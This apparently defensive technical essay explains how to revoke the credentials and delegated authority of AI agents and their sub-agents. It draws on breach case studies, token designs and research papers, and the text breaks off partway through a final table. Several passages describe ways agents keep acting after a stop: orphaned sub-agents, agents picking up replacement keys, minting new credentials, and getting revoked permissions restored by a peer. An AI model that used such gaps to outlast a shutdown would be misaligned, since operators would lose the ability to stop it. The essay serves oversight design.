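GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced in August that administrators could revoke one type of credential at a time. Previously, GitHub's emergency controls applied to all of a user's credentials. The narrower control causes less unintended disruption, so administrators are more likely to use it, but they can also more easily miss a type.

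GitHub's *Revoke authorizations or tokens* distinguishes between deleting a credential and removing its single sign-on authorisation, which blocks the credential from protected company resources. According to GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization*, the screen that organisation owners use to revoke personal tokens works only for the newer "fine-grained" type. "Classic" tokens keep their access until they expire, unless the organisation has restricted them.

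Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens* documents a command that revokes every refresh token Redpanda's AI gateway has issued to one named client application. Access tokens already issued may remain valid for a few more minutes.

These controls select credentials by organisation, user, type or client. An administrator who wants to stop one agent has to work out a separate list of every credential that agent can use.

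### How long secrets stay valid

GitGuardian retests secrets that it found in public code on GitHub. Among those it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. The share is higher for more recent finds, at 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

Owners who revoke a leaked key apparently tend to do it early. In the year between the two tests of the 2022 group, the share of keys still valid fell by about six percentage points, so roughly one in twelve of the keys that worked at the first test had stopped working by the second. If that rate continued, half of the remaining keys would still work nearly eight years later.

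The figure warrants some caution because GitGuardian profits from concern about leaked secrets and does not state how many secrets it retested. The figure also covers only secrets whose validity GitGuardian could check automatically. Public code includes hobby projects and abandoned trials, where a working key may open nothing important, and GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of valid secrets are inherently low-impact. However, GitGuardian runs a free service that emails developers when it finds a secret in their public code, so at least some of these owners probably knew about the leak. A company that leaves a published key active for years is unlikely to be quicker to revoke a key that only a retired agent holds.

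Token Security, which sells products for securing agents, reports that 65.4% of the "agentic chatbots" in its customers' environments had never been used, although their access remained active. It uses the term for chat assistants that users have connected to company systems and data. Token Security doesn't say how many customers or chatbots the figure covers, or how it established that the access was active. The percentage shouldn't be taken as an estimate for companies in general, but it does show that this kind of neglect was common among Token Security's customers, even though someone there was at least checking for it.

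The same research found that 51% of these chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, attributes this to convenience. A fixed key is the quickest way to get a demo working, and many people who build these chatbots know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth.

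### Why owners leave keys in place

The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), another article written by GitGuardian, gives a plausible explanation for why some keys remain valid. A security engineer can see that a key works and is dangerous but usually can't tell which services will fail without it. The developers who do know are busy, and an alert with only a file path and a secret type leaves them to investigate the rest. Other teams manage the identities and the secret stores, and each knows only part of the answer. The key stays in place because revoking it could cause an immediate outage that somebody would be blamed for, while misuse of the key may never happen.

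This can't fully explain Token Security's unused chatbots, because revoking access that nobody has ever used should break nothing unless the chatbot shares its key with something else. Apelblat points to unclear ownership. Business users often create these chatbots outside the usual access reviews, so nobody is responsible for removing them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* recommends that every token have an owning team and an expiry, and that companies decide in advance "who can kill it".

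For a key that is in use, The Hacker News article recommends issuing a replacement, putting it in a secret store, switching every program over to the store, and watching for failures before revoking the old key and confirming that it no longer works. This is good advice for routine maintenance but not for stopping an agent that is doing damage, because the agent keeps the old key until the migration is finished.

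Replacing a key won't lock out a stopped agent that can still read from the secrets store, because the agent will collect the new key too. The administrator therefore has to withdraw the agent's read permission before storing the replacement. If harm is already under way, it is usually better to revoke the old key before the replacement is ready and accept the outage. That decision is much easier if someone has already written down what would stop working.

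### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

A company can do all of this properly and still be exposed through credentials that someone else holds. Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. To record sales leads, it needed access to each company's Salesforce account, where the company keeps customer records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for this access.

Attackers stole those tokens. The dates below come mainly from Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and from Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that was among the victims. The date of the theft comes from an alert by the law firm McDermott, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

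| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers have access to Salesloft's development platform and steal the tokens |
| 8 August | Earliest known use of the tokens against Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Attackers use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 12 to 17 August | Attackers read and copy Cloudflare's support records in Salesforce |
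| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables its Drift account, revokes the associated secrets and removes the software |
| 26 to 29 August | Cloudflare replaces 104 of its API tokens that appeared in the stolen records |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and reports that it has revoked them |
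| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies affected customers |

The stolen access remained valid for the five weeks or more between the theft and its first known use. The revocation on 20 August covered every customer at once, but the attackers had finished with Cloudflare three days earlier.

The revocation of 20 August ended Drift's access to Salesforce but did not affect the email tokens, because Google had issued those. The attackers' only reported use of the email tokens was on 9 August, but the tokens remained a risk until Google revoked them. Larsen and colleagues then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Their instructions list revoking keys, rotating credentials and resetting passwords as separate steps.

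Revoking Drift's access could not disable the 104 API tokens, because they were credentials for Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare did not ask customers for secrets, but some had pasted them into support tickets. The company had to write software to search the stolen text for anything that looked like a secret. Cloudflare found no suspicious activity linked to the tokens. The attack affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media, and each may have had to do a similar search.

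### Vercel and Context.ai, disclosed April 2026

In June 2025, Context.ai released a consumer product whose AI agents helped people build documents and presentations, according to the company's statement *Security Update* (2026). At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, though Vercel was not a customer.

- **March 2026:** Context.ai detected and blocked unauthorised access to its cloud systems. It later concluded that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).
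- **Date not published:** The attacker used the access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there reached Vercel's systems and read customers' environment variables.
- **19 April:** Vercel disclosed the incident, traced it to Context.ai and published the identifier of the Context.ai application, so that other companies could check whether their own staff had authorised it.
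- **22 and 23 April:** Vercel published further findings from a wider search of its logs, which had turned up a small number of additional compromised accounts.
- **16 October:** Vercel declared its remediation complete and closed the incident, 180 days after disclosing it.

Vercel does not date the intrusion, so the time from Context.ai's action in March to the last use of the stolen access is unknown. Context.ai had blocked the intruder from its own systems, but this did not invalidate the token the intruder had already copied. The token was for Google's service, and Google would keep accepting it until it expired or someone revoked the grant.

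Vercel had little reason to look for such a grant. It had no contract with Context.ai, so a list of suppliers would not have included the company. Vercel's Google Workspace administrators could have found the grant in the list of outside applications their users had authorised.

Customers then had to replace their own secrets, because any API key or database password in the exposed variables still worked at the service that had issued it. Vercel could tell customers to do this but couldn't revoke the secrets itself. The variables it reported as exposed did not include those that customers had marked as "sensitive", because Vercel stores these in a form that prevents anyone from reading them back.

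### Credentials issued for one task

Administrators fear revoking a key largely because programs share it. If twelve programs use one key, revoking it to stop one of them also disrupts the other eleven. Giving each program, or better still each task, its own credential lets the administrator know exactly what revoking it will break.

For the bulk order, this could work as follows:

1. The agent's software asks a credential service for access to the ordering system and names the task.
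2. The service checks that the task is still open and that this agent may carry it out.
3. It creates a new login on the ordering system, with permission to place that order and an expiry shortly after the job is due.
4. When the job finishes or someone cancels it, the service deletes the login. If the deletion fails, the expiry still applies.

The ordering system has to allow programs to create and delete logins, which many outside services don't. It can also be hard to decide in advance which permissions a task needs. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that choose a token's permissions by matching them to the task description. They note that the choice may depend on a language model, in which case a poor match could give the agent too much or too little access.

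The agent's software must also authenticate to the credential service. If it uses a stored API key, the company has replaced several long-lived secrets with one that can obtain all the others.

### Workload identity

Workload identity avoids that stored key by having the computing platform confirm the program's identity. SPIFFE is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When a program requests an identity, a SPIRE component on its machine checks facts such as the account it runs under or the container that holds it. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the program receives a short-lived signed document that identifies it. The program presents this document to other services and gets a new one before the old one expires.

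Someone could copy the document, but the copy would soon expire. Nobody has to paste a key into a configuration file. To stop the program, the administrator deletes its entry. The program then receives no new documents, and its last one expires like any other self-contained token. GitGuardian recommends this approach as the long-term way to eliminate stored secrets for AI agents and other programs.

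Workload identity works best inside a company's own systems, because an outside supplier may accept only API keys. It also identifies a program rather than a task, so if one program runs forty agents for different departments, deleting the program's entry stops all forty. To stop one agent without the others, the company needs a separate identity for each agent or a service that issues a narrower credential for each task.

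### Brokers that keep the secret

If an outside service requires a long-lived key, the company can keep the key away from the agent by storing it with a broker, a program that makes requests on the agent's behalf. The agent identifies itself to the broker and describes the request. The broker checks that the request is allowed, adds the key, sends the request to the outside service and returns the answer to the agent without the key.

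When an ordinary secret store hands over a secret, it creates another copy. Zhou and Zhang describe two research designs that instead keep the credential with an intermediary. In MiniScope, the intermediary handles requests for one session and never exposes reusable credentials to the agent. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation.

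A broker makes stopping an agent much simpler. The administrator sets the broker to refuse the purchasing agent's requests, and the agent can't use the key from its next request on. The key doesn't change, so the invoice system and everything else that depends on the key keep working, and nobody has to find out what revoking it would break.

This works only if the broker is the agent's only way to use the key. When a company moves an existing key into a broker, old copies in files and logs still work, so the company has to replace the key once as part of the move. The broker also needs to block requests that create new credentials. Otherwise, an agent with permission to manage the supplier account could request a new API key, receive it in the reply and use it directly.

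A broker is a single point of failure, so when it goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. A broker that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for nearly nine hours a year. Running several copies helps, though a faulty update can take them all down together. I expect this is tolerable for most agents, since an office can manage without its purchasing agent for an afternoon. An agent that runs part of a hospital or a power station needs a fallback, but a spare key kept for emergencies is another long-lived secret that somebody has to control.

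Theft is the more serious part of the objection, and the two cases above support it. Salesloft and Context.ai each held tokens for many users in one place, and a breach at one company exposed accounts at many others. Cloudflare said the Drift attack had reached hundreds of organisations "through a single integration point". A hosted broker that holds keys for thousands of companies would be at least as attractive to a thief.

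But a company without a broker still has points of failure. If GitGuardian's figure is typical, a machine holds eight copies of each working key, and a thief needs only one. After a breach of the broker, the company at least has a list of the keys to replace, whereas Cloudflare had to search support tickets to find out what it had lost. The broker is also a single system to defend, and the company can keep it apart from the agents, which read email and web pages from strangers.

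On balance, a broker is worth having for any key that can spend money or change important data, if the company limits what one breach can expose. For example, it can run separate brokers for purchasing and payroll, and restrict each key so that the outside service accepts it only from that broker's network address. The choice is less clear for a small company, which will probably rent its broker from a supplier. It then has to ask what Drift's customers had to ask in August 2025: which tokens the supplier holds, who can revoke them, and how soon the supplier would tell anyone they had been stolen.

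## Revoking authority passed from agent to agent

A broker that refuses the purchasing agent's requests does not stop the sub-agent that compares suppliers, because the sub-agent reaches the order system with its own token. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across company boundaries, lists the risk that sub-agents keep running unsupervised after an operator terminates the supervisor agent that launched them. The framework recommends that interrupting a supervisor should also interrupt everything below it. That requires knowing what is below the supervisor, which depends largely on how the supervisor passed on its authority.

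### Token exchange in OAuth

A parent could simply give the sub-agent a copy of its own token. Revoking that token would then cover both agents, but until then the sub-agent would have all of its parent's rights, and logs could not tell the two apart. Token exchange avoids this by giving the sub-agent a separate token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define the OAuth version. If the sub-agent got its 09:55 token this way, the steps were roughly as follows:

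1. The sub-agent's software sends the issuer two tokens. The `subject_token` represents the party it wants to act for, which is the purchasing agent. The optional `actor_token` represents the sub-agent itself. The request can also name the service where the sub-agent will use the new token and the rights it wants there.
2. The issuer validates both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the exchange. The subject token may contain a `may_act` claim that identifies who is allowed to act for the subject.
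3. The issuer returns a new token, its type and, normally, its lifetime. If the new token carries different rights from those the sub-agent asked for, the reply has to list them.
4. The sub-agent presents the new token to the order system, which checks it like any other.

The issuer can record the handover in an `act` claim. The new token's subject is still the purchasing agent, and `act` identifies the sub-agent as the current actor. If the sub-agent passes work to a price-checking agent through another exchange, the next token lists the price checker in `act` and nests the sub-agent inside it. If a request has no actor token, the new token identifies only the subject, which the standard calls impersonation.

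Under RFC 8693, the nested names of earlier actors are "informational only", and an enforcement point must base its decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. If an administrator disables the sub-agent in the middle of this chain, the price checker's token still names it, but an order system that follows the standard must not refuse the token for that reason.

The standard also does not require a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event. The old token's expiry may influence the new one's, but later changes to the old token need not carry over. They write that passing on a revocation may be desirable but leave the choice to each implementation. This is partly because RFC 8693 defines only a request and a reply, and leaves the behaviour of the tokens to others. A link would also be hard to require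 because an issuer can accept a token from another company's server and may never learn that the other company has revoked it.

In one of the standard's examples, the issuer accepts a token with about ten minutes left and returns one that lasts an hour, so the new token expires about 50 minutes after the old one. The issuer may also include a refresh token if the client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid, so a sub-agent can keep renewing its access after its parent has lost access.

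### Vault's tree of tokens

HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store, records which token a program used to create another. Revoking that parent token normally revokes its children and their children, along with the temporary database logins and other short-lived secrets that those tokens obtained.

The exception is an orphan token, which has no parent. A program with enough privileges can request one, and Vault also creates one at login for most of its ordinary login methods. Suppose the purchasing agent creates a token for one sub-agent, while a second sub-agent logs in to Vault with its own machine identity. Revoking the purchasing agent's token stops only the first sub-agent, even though both do the purchasing agent's work. An administrator can also revoke a parent token and leave its children valid as orphans, which makes it possible to replace a supervising agent without interrupting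 its sub-agents.

Vault can do this because it both issues and checks its tokens, so the whole tree is in one system. An OAuth issuer could keep a similar record of its exchanges, but self-contained tokens would still work until they expired.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow offline

In Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2014, the parent can make a narrower token without contacting the issuer at all. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier, and computes a signature from them with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can run backwards. A holder can then add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the current signature as the key for the next one:

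*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, caveat *i*)

The agent passes on the caveats but only the latest signature. A sub-agent that receives a token limited to orders under £200 can add "stationery only", but it can't remove the £200 limit, because that would require the earlier signature. The enforcement point holds *k*, so it can recompute the chain and confirm that nobody has removed a caveat.

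Biscuit builds on the same idea with public-key signatures, so an enforcement point can verify a token without holding a secret that would let it create one. The issuer signs the first block, and each holder can append blocks that restrict the authority granted by earlier ones.

Neither format requires the issuer to do anything after it issues the first token, so the issuer may not know the narrower copies exist. The purchasing agent could make 500 of them in a second, and the issuer's database would still show one token. With Macaroons, the enforcement point can stop the agent and every copy at once by refusing the original identifier.

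Biscuit allows a finer cut because every block has its own revocation identifier. An enforcement point refuses a token if any of its blocks is on the revocation list. Consider three blocks:

| Revoked block | Who added it | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| "May place orders" | The issuer | Purchasing agent, sub-agent and price checker |
| "Under £200" | The purchasing agent, for the sub-agent | Sub-agent and price checker |
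| "Read prices only" | The sub-agent, for the price checker | Price checker |

This works well for stopping a whole branch, because the administrator can list one identifier to revoke every descendant, including those nobody has counted. Stopping just the sub-agent is harder. The purchasing agent created the "under £200" block offline, so only the agents that have handled the token and any enforcement point that has received it have the block's identifier. If the sub-agent hasn't made a request yet and the purchasing agent kept no log, the administrator has to revoke the issuer's block and stop all three. Even if the administrator can revoke the sub-agent's token, a purchasing agent that is still running can immediately give the sub-agent a replacement with a new identifier.

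As with other tokens, this works only if the enforcement points have a current revocation list. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design that uses similar tokens to share computation between organisations, leaves immediate revocation to future work.

### Which agents should lose authority

So far each agent has had one parent. In practice, several supervisors may share a specialist agent, and if one supervisor loses authority, it isn't obvious which other agents should lose it too.

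Suppose a company, U, authorises two agents, A and B. Both authorise a third agent, C, and C authorises D. If U withdraws A's authority, a tree cascade, the method that suits Vault's single-parent tokens, revokes A and everything below it. C and D therefore stop too, even though B still authorises C.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that withdrawing a grant should revoke only the agents that have no other chain of grants back to the company. In symbols:

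*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

*G* is the graph of grants, and *e* is the grant to withdraw. Reach(*G*) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a trusted starting point, and the backslash means "without". The rule therefore gives the set of agents that had authority before *e* was withdrawn but no longer have it afterwards.

Before the change, A, B, C and D all have authority. Removing the grant from U to A takes authority away only from A, because the company can still reach B, then C through B and D through C.

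| Withdrawn grants | VERA's rule | Tree cascade | Two single results, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| U to A | A | A, C, D | – |
| U to B | B | B, C, D | – |
| Both | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B |

In the last row, withdrawing either grant alone leaves C with another source of authority, so neither individual result includes C or D. If the system calculates both results from the original graph and combines them, C and D stay active even though they have no remaining source of authority. Removing the grants one at a time gives the right answer if the system updates the graph before calculating the second result. An incident team that revokes twenty grants in parallel could easily make this mistake.

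The rule works only if one surviving chain of delegation is enough to authorize an agent. Some companies require two supervisors to approve an action, in which case C should stop as soon as either withdraws approval. A system also has to apply the rule separately to each permission. If A let C place orders and B let it read the catalogue, C should lose the right to order when A's authority is revoked, but it can stay active and keep reading the catalogue.

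### How VERA performed

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each and recorded which agents handed work to which others. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent, and in eight, agents from different organisations shared a specialist.

In a replay of 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant, a tree cascade revoked the right set of agents 35.7% of the time. In all 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another valid parent, the cascade wrongly revoked that agent. Revocation confined to one organisation's records was right in 49% of the withdrawals, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation.

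VERA's rule was right in all 1,960 cases, but only because the rule also defines the right answer. The useful results are how often the simpler methods differ from it and how quickly a system can apply it. Finding the affected agents took about two milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents. Checking the signed evidence took nearly half a second, but a service needs to do this only when a revocation arrives, not at every request.

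Liu and colleagues also tested the batch problem on random graphs. Combining results calculated separately for each withdrawal missed at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals. They present this as a correctness problem and don't claim that real systems fail that often. That seems right, because random graphs may look nothing like the network of agents in a company.

The LangGraph figures need the same caution because the researchers designed the workloads. They also examined 28 outside applications and extracted 47 graphs, 31 of which had an agent or step with several parents. These graphs show how control passes through a program, but a step doesn't necessarily get its authority from the step before it. Shared specialists are evidently common enough to plan for, but nobody has yet measured how common they are in live systems. VERA also has a limitation: it determines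 which agents should lose authority but doesn't notify them.

### Revocations with different purposes

Hagström and co-authors had already set out the main choices in *Revocations – a classification* (2001), a paper on access control in general. They distinguish revocations by three properties:

- **Propagation:** a local revocation affects only the direct recipient of a permission, while a global one also affects those who received it through that recipient.
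- **Dominance:** a weak revocation leaves grants from other parties in place, while a strong one also removes grants from parties whose own authority depends on the revoker.
- **Resilience:** a deletion removes a grant, which somebody can later restore with a new one, while a negative permission acts as a standing ban that overrides other grants.

In these terms VERA's rule is a global, weak deletion. This suits a reorganisation, in which A no longer needs its access and B's work should carry on. It is less suitable for stopping an agent that is doing damage, because B, if it is allowed to delegate, can give A the same permission back, perhaps because A asked for it. An administrator who wants A to stay stopped needs to ban A as well as delete the permission.

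C may also be affected if an attacker took over A before the company withdrew A's authority. B still legitimately authorises C, but C may be halfway through a job that the attacker requested. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may use at a given moment. When someone reports that A is compromised, the enforcement point can restrict requests that depend on A without affecting C's work for B. This works only if each request identifies the chain of delegation behind it. The model also relies on somebody noticing the compromise, and Khan and Syed present it with worked examples but haven't tested it in a running system.

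### The history a system has to keep

A company can calculate these results only if it has recorded who authorised whom directly, because a list of current permissions isn't enough. Suppose one company authorises agent A, which authorises agent C. A second company does the same but also authorises C directly. In both companies, A and C have the same permissions, and C's authority can be traced to both A and the company. If A's authority is revoked, C should stop in the first company but continue in the second, where it still has the company's direct authorisation.

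*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much information a system must store to get such cases right. With *N* agents, any of which may authorise any other, and *r* separate permissions, a system without revocation needs about *rN* bits, one for each pairing of agent and permission. A system with revocation needs on the order of *rN*² bits, because it must record which grants exist and not just who has access.

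With 100 agents and one permission, recording who holds the permission takes 100 bits, while recording who granted it to whom takes about 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. For 50 permissions, the record of grants would take about 63 kilobytes. Real records also need names, dates and signatures. The difficulty is that many systems never record the grants, or discard them once they have worked out the current permissions, rather than that the records take too much storage.

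Choi and colleagues also prove that better reasoning can't make up for missing records. If each grant in a set is equally likely to exist or not, a system that has kept half of the information about the set will be wrong at least 11% of the time when asked whether a randomly chosen grant exists. Better reasoning can reduce the errors of a system that uses its records badly, but the system can't get below that limit without looking at the original history again.

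The experiments tested whether language models could make these decisions. Each test paired two histories that had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers, and a model had to get both right. Given only a short extract of events, four open-weight models each solved zero to two of 16 pairs. When they also received a trusted "allow" or "deny" for the request, they solved 15 or 16.

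This doesn't show much about the models' reasoning. A 256-token extract may leave out the grant that matters, and in a related test of GPT-5.6 the two extracts in each pair were identical, so no model could have told them apart. In the successful condition, the models mainly had to repeat an answer. The memory tests are more informative. Models that updated their own notes as events arrived sometimes produced invalid records, and sometimes gave the wrong answer even when their notes passed the researchers' checks. The exact scores mean little with so few pairs, but the results support the ordinary engineering precaution of keeping the grants in a database and having a program check them before any action goes ahead.

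### Authority that lapses without its parent

Even with good records, some agents can't be reached. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is offline when an administrator revokes its ancestor. Later it comes back online, or starts a child, and presents a grant it stored earlier. Their solution is to check the complete ancestry at every protected action, whether or not the agent received the revocation. The checking service must have current information for this to work.

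Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a design that needs no revocation message. A sub-agent's credential works only alongside a recent signed statement, called a heartbeat, from its parent:

1. The parent creates a credential for the sub-agent that is tied to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a new heartbeat that contains the number of the current ten-second interval.
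3. The sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to each request and signs the two together.
4. The enforcement point checks the signatures and uses its own clock to confirm that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old.

If the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old and the sub-agent can no longer authenticate. The longest this can take is:

window ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

*W*max is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the largest difference between the clocks. With Deochake's recommended settings of 30 and 10 seconds, the limit is 40 seconds plus any clock difference. The measured maximum was 39.2 seconds. This is a lease in that the right lapses unless somebody renews it, but the enforcement point can check whether it has lapsed without contacting a central server.

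Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement on OAuth by comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. In one experiment, five agents backed by a language model kept calling tools after Deochake killed their supervisor. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds before the test ended and could have continued for nearly an hour. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and then none. At the same rate, the recommended settings would allow about 160 calls in 40 seconds.

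An enforcement point can't distinguish a stopped parent from a healthy one whose heartbeats aren't arriving. If a network fault cuts off the parent, all of its sub-agents freeze within 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. If the purchasing agent takes 90 seconds to restart after a routine update, its sub-agents lose access for the last 50 to 60 seconds.

In Deochake's simulation, legitimate agents were wrongly refused 0.15% of the time when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% of the time when 30% were lost. These low rates depend on each heartbeat being lost independently, but a failed machine or network link loses all of them at once. A company can allow a grace period or let the parent sign some heartbeats in advance. Either option keeps sub-agents working through a longer outage, but can also let them work longer after a real stop. A grace period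 of six intervals raises the limit from 40 seconds to 100 seconds.

The design also depends on what the administrator stops. In the 10:00 example, the administrator disables the purchasing agent's account but leaves its process running, so the process would keep signing heartbeats and the sub-agent would keep working. To prevent this, the purchasing agent has to depend on heartbeats from a service the company controls, so that the company can cut off the agent and everything below it. A thief who has copied the purchasing agent's signing key can also produce heartbeats indefinitely. In that case the company has to make every enforcement point reject the key, and the design loses the advantage of working offline.

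Macaroons can do something similar, because a caveat can require a separate proof from another service. A proof that lasts 30 seconds would let a revoked agent keep acting for only about as long as a heartbeat would. Deochake objects that such a proof stays valid until it expires, but a heartbeat does too.

### The IETF drafts of 2026

The proposals for agent delegation below are Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates it. None of these drafts is a standard, and a company that builds on one should expect it to change or disappear.

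*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) makes narrowing a rule that an enforcement point can check. Each token lists the tools its holder may use and limits on their inputs, and a derived token may keep or reduce these rights but not extend them. A counter rises by one at each handover, up to a fixed maximum depth. Every token must expire within a maximum lifetime. The enforcement point can check the whole chain without contacting the issuer but, like other local checks, this misses tokens revoked before they expire. The March version of the paper carried an expiry date of 17 September 2026.

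Two other drafts focus on recording the chain accurately. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 allows nested `act` claims but has no common rules for extending or validating the path they describe. The draft defines six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain a token discloses. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to write `act` claims in several kinds of OAuth token. Revoking part of a chain requires knowing who is in it, but recording the chain doesn't limit or end anyone's rights.

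The Agent Passport System, a draft from February, does address revocation. According to Liu and colleagues, it gives each delegation a single parent, and revoking a delegation is meant to revoke every delegation below it. This is simple and leaves no agent with leftover authority, provided the revocation reaches them all. In the example with A and B, however, it would stop C from acting for either of them.

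### Extending OAuth or passing capabilities

The drafts reflect a wider disagreement about whether agents should go back to the issuer each time they pass on authority, or carry their authority in tokens they can narrow themselves. Security researchers call these tokens capabilities.

The argument for extending OAuth is that the issuer takes part in every handover and can keep a complete record. VERA's rule requires such a record, and ResidualAuth's results show the need for it. The issuer can also refuse the next exchange once an administrator has stopped the parent agent. Many companies already run an OAuth issuer, and their staff know how it works.

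Niyikiza objects that a round trip to the issuer at every handover is impractical for agents that call tools in rapid succession, work across organisations or have unreliable connections. Within one company, speed is the weakest of these objections. Each call to the language model took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds in Deochake's tests, so an exchange that takes a fraction of a second would hardly slow an agent down. The other two objections are stronger, because no agent can delegate when the issuer fails, and two companies may not have an issuer they both trust.

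Capabilities keep working in those conditions, and each one carries evidence of its own ancestry. An enforcement point that sees a revoked ancestor in the chain can refuse the token even if nobody knew the token existed, so it matters less that the issuer doesn't know about every copy. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system built this way. A delegated token can't have a larger budget or a later expiry than its parent, and it must have fewer handovers left. A gateway checks every link for revocation before it allows a call. The paper's benchmarks test resistance to malicious instructions and don't measure how quickly a revocation takes effect.

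Chains also handle shared agents well. C would hold one token from A and another from B. If the company revokes both A and B, both tokens fail. If it revokes only A, the token from B still works, and no one has to apply VERA's rule. D may then need a new token, because the one it holds could have come through A, and C would have to derive the replacement from B's token. That brief interruption is a much smaller problem than leaving D active with no authority behind it.

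For agents that work inside one company, extending OAuth seems the better choice, mainly because an administrator can look up who has authority before deciding what to revoke. Capabilities make more sense when a chain of delegation crosses into other companies or has to work offline. A company that already uses token exchange doesn't need to wait for a draft to become a standard, since RFC 8693 lets an issuer revoke a new token when an administrator revokes the old one. The issuer can do this by storing the old token's identifier beside each new one.

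## Queued, scheduled and running work that continues after a stop

Even if the administrator has revoked every token that the purchasing agent and its sub-agent hold, the bulk order still goes out at 14:00. The agent handed that job over before the stop, and the system that runs it has its own key.

### One job from submission to effect

A job queue lets one program request work and another program, called a worker, do it later. Suppose the agent queues the bulk order at 09:58. Its software sends a message with the list of items, and the queue returns a confirmation that it has accepted the job. The agent's process then has nothing more to do with the order. At 14:00 a worker picks up the message, builds the order and submits it to the supplier. If the supplier's system doesn't respond, the worker tries again. Once the supplier accepts the order, the worker deletes the message.

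| Stage | Where the order is | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and waiting | In storage, as a message | Deleting the message, or withdrawing the key that the workers use |
| Picked up | In a worker's memory, with the message still in storage | A check by the worker, withdrawing the key, or ending the worker and deleting the message |
| Submitted | On its way to the supplier, or already there | The supplier's system, if it refuses the order |
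| Failed and waiting for a retry | Back in storage | Deleting the message, or withdrawing the key |
| Completed | In the supplier's order book | Nothing, though the company can ask the supplier to cancel |

Ending the agent's process appears nowhere in the last column. It would have worked only before 09:58.

The submitted stage is the most awkward, because for a few seconds the company can't tell whether the order exists. A lost reply from the supplier looks the same as a lost request. If someone kills the worker at that moment, the supplier may already have the order, and a retry could create a second one.

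Zhu and Wang similarly argue that the effect of cancelling an agent's task depends on how far the task has progressed. A proposed task can often be thrown away. An accepted one may already have an entry in a durable queue, a running one may have passed credentials to others, and one that is nearly finished may complete before the cancellation arrives.

### Checking permission at queueing or at the effect

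The company has to choose when to check that the agent may place this order. If it checks only when the queue accepts the job at 09:58, the order goes out at 14:00 even if the administrator disables the agent's account in between. If it checks at 14:00, it finds the account disabled and drops the job. Programmers call the delay between the check and the action the gap between time of check and time of use. It lasts milliseconds in most programs, but here the queue extends it to four hours.

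Checking authority when a job is scheduled lets the agent learn of a refusal while it can still do something about it, and means the issuer doesn't have to be available when the job runs. Some jobs should outlast the person who created them, but they should run on authority that also lasts, rather than skip the check at run time. For example, if a payroll clerk schedules Friday's salaries on Monday and leaves the company on Wednesday, the salaries should still be paid. If the job runs on the payroll department's authority, it will pass a check on Friday because that authority is still valid.

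A late check also needs something to test, and that depends on what the worker presents at 14:00:

| What the worker uses | Nobody stops the agent | Administrator disables the agent's account at 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access token from 09:50 | Order fails, because the token expired at 10:50 | Order fails for the same reason |
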